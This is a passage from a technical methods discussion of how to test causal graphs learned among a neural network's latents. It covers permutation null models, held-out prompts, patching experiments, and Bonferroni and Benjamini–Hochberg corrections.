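With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. The researcher can also restrict the swaps to latents with similar firing rates. Each further restriction rules out another trivial explanation for the overlap but leaves fewer possible shuffles. If every latent is in its own group, no swaps are possible and the test has no power.

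Petersen recommends simulation in such cases because the exact hypergeometric result holds only when edges are placed uniformly at random. Deng and colleagues' comparison with random graphs is the basic version of her control.

None of these null models helps if both graphs come from the same prompts. In the earlier example of 64 unrelated variables and 300 prompts, about 34 pairs passed the BIC threshold by chance. A baseline that keeps the 34 strongest correlations from the same prompts would contain nearly all of those pairs, so the two graphs would agree almost perfectly even though every edge would be false. The baseline and the recovered graph should therefore come from different prompts.

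### Testing a graph without a reference

Shuffled labels are also useful when there is no reference graph. *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2025) compares a graph directly with data by testing the independences that the causal Markov condition implies for each variable given its parents, and counting how many the data violate.

The number of violations is hard to interpret on its own. Independence tests can reject true independences more often than their nominal 5%, especially when they condition on many variables, and hidden common causes produce further violations. Eulig and colleagues therefore shuffle the graph's labels and repeat the count. A shuffled graph implies the same number of independences, with the same numbers of conditioning variables, so the tests have as many chances to reject one.

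The method gives two p-values. The first is the share of shuffled graphs that have no more violations than the original. The second is the share that are Markov equivalent to the original, which indicates whether the test could detect errors in the graph. For a chain of three latents, two of the six orders keep the same latent in the middle, so the second share is 1/3. For the diamond used to illustrate GES, it is 1/12. Both shares exceed 5%, so at that level the graphs are too small or too symmetrical for the test to reject.

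If the share of equivalent graphs is below 5%, Eulig and colleagues use the other p-value to test the graph. Unusually, a value above 5% means the data falsify the graph, because it fits them no better than a random relabelling does. A lower value means the graph has survived the test, which does not prove it correct.

Their results on real data show why the comparison is necessary. In a dataset on cars, the data violated half of the independences implied by the accepted graph, but the graph's p-value was 0.03. The protein data violated 8%, with a p-value of 0.031. A rule that allowed violations of at most 5% of the implied independences would have rejected both graphs.

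Incorrect graphs often did no better than the shuffled ones. Eulig and colleagues simulated experts who knew all the edges among some of the variables and guessed the rest. On the three real datasets, the test rejected the graphs of experts who knew at most 80% of the variables. It also rejected graphs with at least half as many errors as true edges.

Discovery algorithms did no better. On the protein data, the average p-value was 0.55 for NOTEARS, 0.07 for CAM (an algorithm for nonlinear relations) and 0.04 for LiNGAM. Even LiNGAM's structural Hamming distance (SHD) was slightly larger than the number of edges in the reference graph, so an empty graph would have had a lower SHD.

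With 100 shuffles and a flexible independence test, the test took about eight minutes for 100 variables, so it would be fast enough for 64 latents. If the latents come from several layers, it would be better to shuffle within each layer. Otherwise, a graph could score better than the shuffled graphs just by connecting latents in neighbouring layers, which are likely to be the most strongly correlated.

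Eulig and colleagues advise caution when testing a graph on the same data an algorithm used to learn it. PC and GES choose edges that fit the observed independences, so testing those independences again provides little evidence that the graph is correct. Petersen suggests splitting the data when there is enough of it. Eulig and colleagues also point to *Self-Compatibility* (2023), which runs an algorithm on different subsets of the variables and checks whether the resulting graphs are consistent with each other.

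The coherence score of Faltenbacher and colleagues is another option, and in their experiments it served as a rough proxy for SHD. But it misses some errors, and statistical errors can make a correct graph look incoherent.

### Looking for edges beyond the reference

The 16 edges in the recovered graph but not in the reference could be errors or real influences that the reference omits. The overlap test cannot distinguish these cases. Distinguishing them requires a prediction from the baseline, a test on new prompts and an experiment in the network.

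#### Predicting the edges from a baseline

A researcher can begin by checking how much of the recovered graph follows from simple properties of each pair. One way is a logistic regression for the probability p_ij that the algorithm joins latents i and j:

ln(p_ij / (1 − p_ij)) = β₀ + β₁ |r_ij| + β₂ s_ij + β₃ d_ij + β₄ ln(f_i f_j),

where r_ij is the latents' correlation, s_ij is the similarity of their decoder directions, d_ij is the number of layers between them, and f_i and f_j are their firing rates. The researcher fits the regression on pairs among half of the latents and makes predictions for pairs among the other half, because pairs that share a latent are not independent.

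If the regression ranks nearly every recovered edge above nearly every pair the algorithm left unconnected, the algorithm has mostly reproduced the baseline. Surplus edges to which the regression assigns a low probability deserve the most attention. They include cases where conditioning on other variables changed the result, which is the main thing causal discovery can add to a list of correlations.

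#### Testing the remaining edges on new prompts

Suppose A → C is a surplus edge and A comes from an earlier layer. The reference implies that A and C are independent given C's parents in the reference. If they are still dependent given those parents when tested on new prompts, the edge reflects a dependence the reference does not explain.

Testing the edges on the same prompts used to find them would be circular. With 300 prompts, any edge that GES adds to an empty graph already has a p-value below about 0.017, so all 16 surplus edges could be false and still pass a test at the 5% level. On new prompts, fewer than one of 16 false edges would pass that test on average.

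The split should keep all tokens from a prompt together, and preferably all prompts from the same template. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) follows a similar plan for circuits, with one set of prompts for discovery, 100 others for validation and another 100 for the final test. A hundred prompts may be enough for some patching experiments, but a partial correlation test on 100 rows would miss a true value of 0.2 about half the time.

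One can also hold out a relation between variables instead of rows of data. *Cross-Validating Causal Discovery via Leave-One-Variable-Out* tests a causal model's prediction for two variables whose relation the algorithm did not use for learning. There is no obvious way to make this prediction from a list of correlations, so success would be evidence that the causal graph adds something beyond them.

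A dependence on new prompts can still come from a hidden common cause, which no number of prompts would rule out.

#### Patching surplus edges and matched non-edges

In the last step, the researcher uses patching to measure the direct effect of A on C for each surplus edge A → C, in the same way as for a projected edge. Patching measures this effect by intervening on the network itself, whereas the Causal Fidelity Score takes its effects from a fitted regression.

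Many pairs of latents in neighbouring layers would show some effect, so each surplus edge should be compared with a matched non-edge. This is a pair from the same two layers, with similar correlation and firing rates, that neither graph joins. If the surplus edges have larger effects than their matches, the algorithm has found something beyond correlation and layer order. If the effects are similar, the surplus edges are no better than other correlated pairs.

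With 16 surplus edges, a sign test is enough. If the algorithm does no better than chance, each surplus edge has an even chance of having a larger effect than its match. The surplus edges would then have the larger effect in at least 12 of the 16 comparisons with a probability of 0.038, and in at least 11 with a probability of 0.105. The test assumes independent comparisons, so no latent should appear in many of them.

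Finding good matches can be difficult. Algorithms tend to join the most strongly correlated pairs, which leaves few unjoined pairs with equally strong correlations. The researcher can then patch a random sample of all pairs and fit

effect_ij = a + b × baseline_ij + c × recovered_ij + error,

where baseline_ij is the probability predicted from the simple properties and recovered_ij is 1 for a recovered edge and 0 otherwise. A clearly positive c means that the recovered graph predicts effects better than the baseline alone does.

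Neither version works for latents from a single layer, like those of Meherab and colleagues, because every effect would be zero.

None of the activation studies described earlier reports this comparison. Yin and colleagues come fairly close. They remove edges from their circuit on the CoLA sentences and report that a small subset of the edges, with the latents they connect, governs the prediction. But they test this on the same sentences they used to learn the circuit, and they measure the edges' importance for the final prediction rather than the effect of one latent on another.

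Patching some of the 21 missed edges is also worthwhile. If their effects are close to zero, the reference may be wrong, and the algorithm may have correctly left them out.

### Multiple tests and choices made in advance

Testing 16 surplus edges separately at the 5% level gives a 56% chance of at least one false discovery if none of the edges is real and the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so each edge needs a p-value below 0.0031. The correction suits a researcher who wants to be confident in every edge.

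The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false edges among those accepted. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one for which

p_(k) ≤ 0.05 k / m,

and accepts that edge and all those before it. Suppose the six smallest p-values are 0.0005, 0.002, 0.004, 0.009, 0.012 and 0.03, and the other ten are above 0.05. Bonferroni accepts two edges, and Benjamini–Hochberg accepts five. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence.

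Choices made before the final test can matter more than the number of edges. A researcher can try several GES penalties, ways to average latents and thresholds for the reference, then report the combination with the best overlap. With ten independent attempts, the chance of getting at least one p-value below 0.05 by chance alone is 40%. The figure is smaller when the settings are related, but it usually stays well above 5%. Tuning the number of edges on the data also invalidates the hypergeometric test, which treats that number as fixed.

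Researchers make such choices differently even on the same protein data. The accepted graph has 17 edges in Ejaz and Bareinboim's paper, 19 in Eulig and colleagues' and 20 in Petersen's. NOTEARS has an SHD of 22 in Petersen's comparison and about 53 in Eulig and colleagues'. A difference of one reference edge cannot explain that gap, so Petersen and Eulig's group must have run the algorithm, prepared the data or counted errors differently.

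Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue more broadly that researchers' choices bias evaluations of causal methods, often unintentionally. They examined RealCause, a tool that learns from real data and generates test datasets with known effects. Its original paper reports an error of 0.17 for an average effect of 4.02. Changing only the random seed raised the mean error to 0.38, with a worst case of 1.77. Changing the dataset version raised it to 0.95, with a worst case of 9.45. A causal method that ranked best under one seed could also rank among the worst under another.

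For a graph of latents, the researcher should fix the following before comparing it with the reference:

- the latents, the prompts and how to split them;
- the algorithm and its penalty;
- the reference, its threshold and any projection;
- the treatment of undirected edges;
- the main measure of agreement and the null model.

If there is no good reason to prefer one penalty, the researcher can try several and correct for the choice by shuffling the feature labels. They apply each shuffle to all the recovered graphs at once and measure each penalty's overlap relative to its own average under shuffling. They record the highest value from each shuffle, then compare the highest value from the real labels with these. The correction automatically accounts for the similarity between settings, and it takes little extra computation because GES does not need to be rerun.
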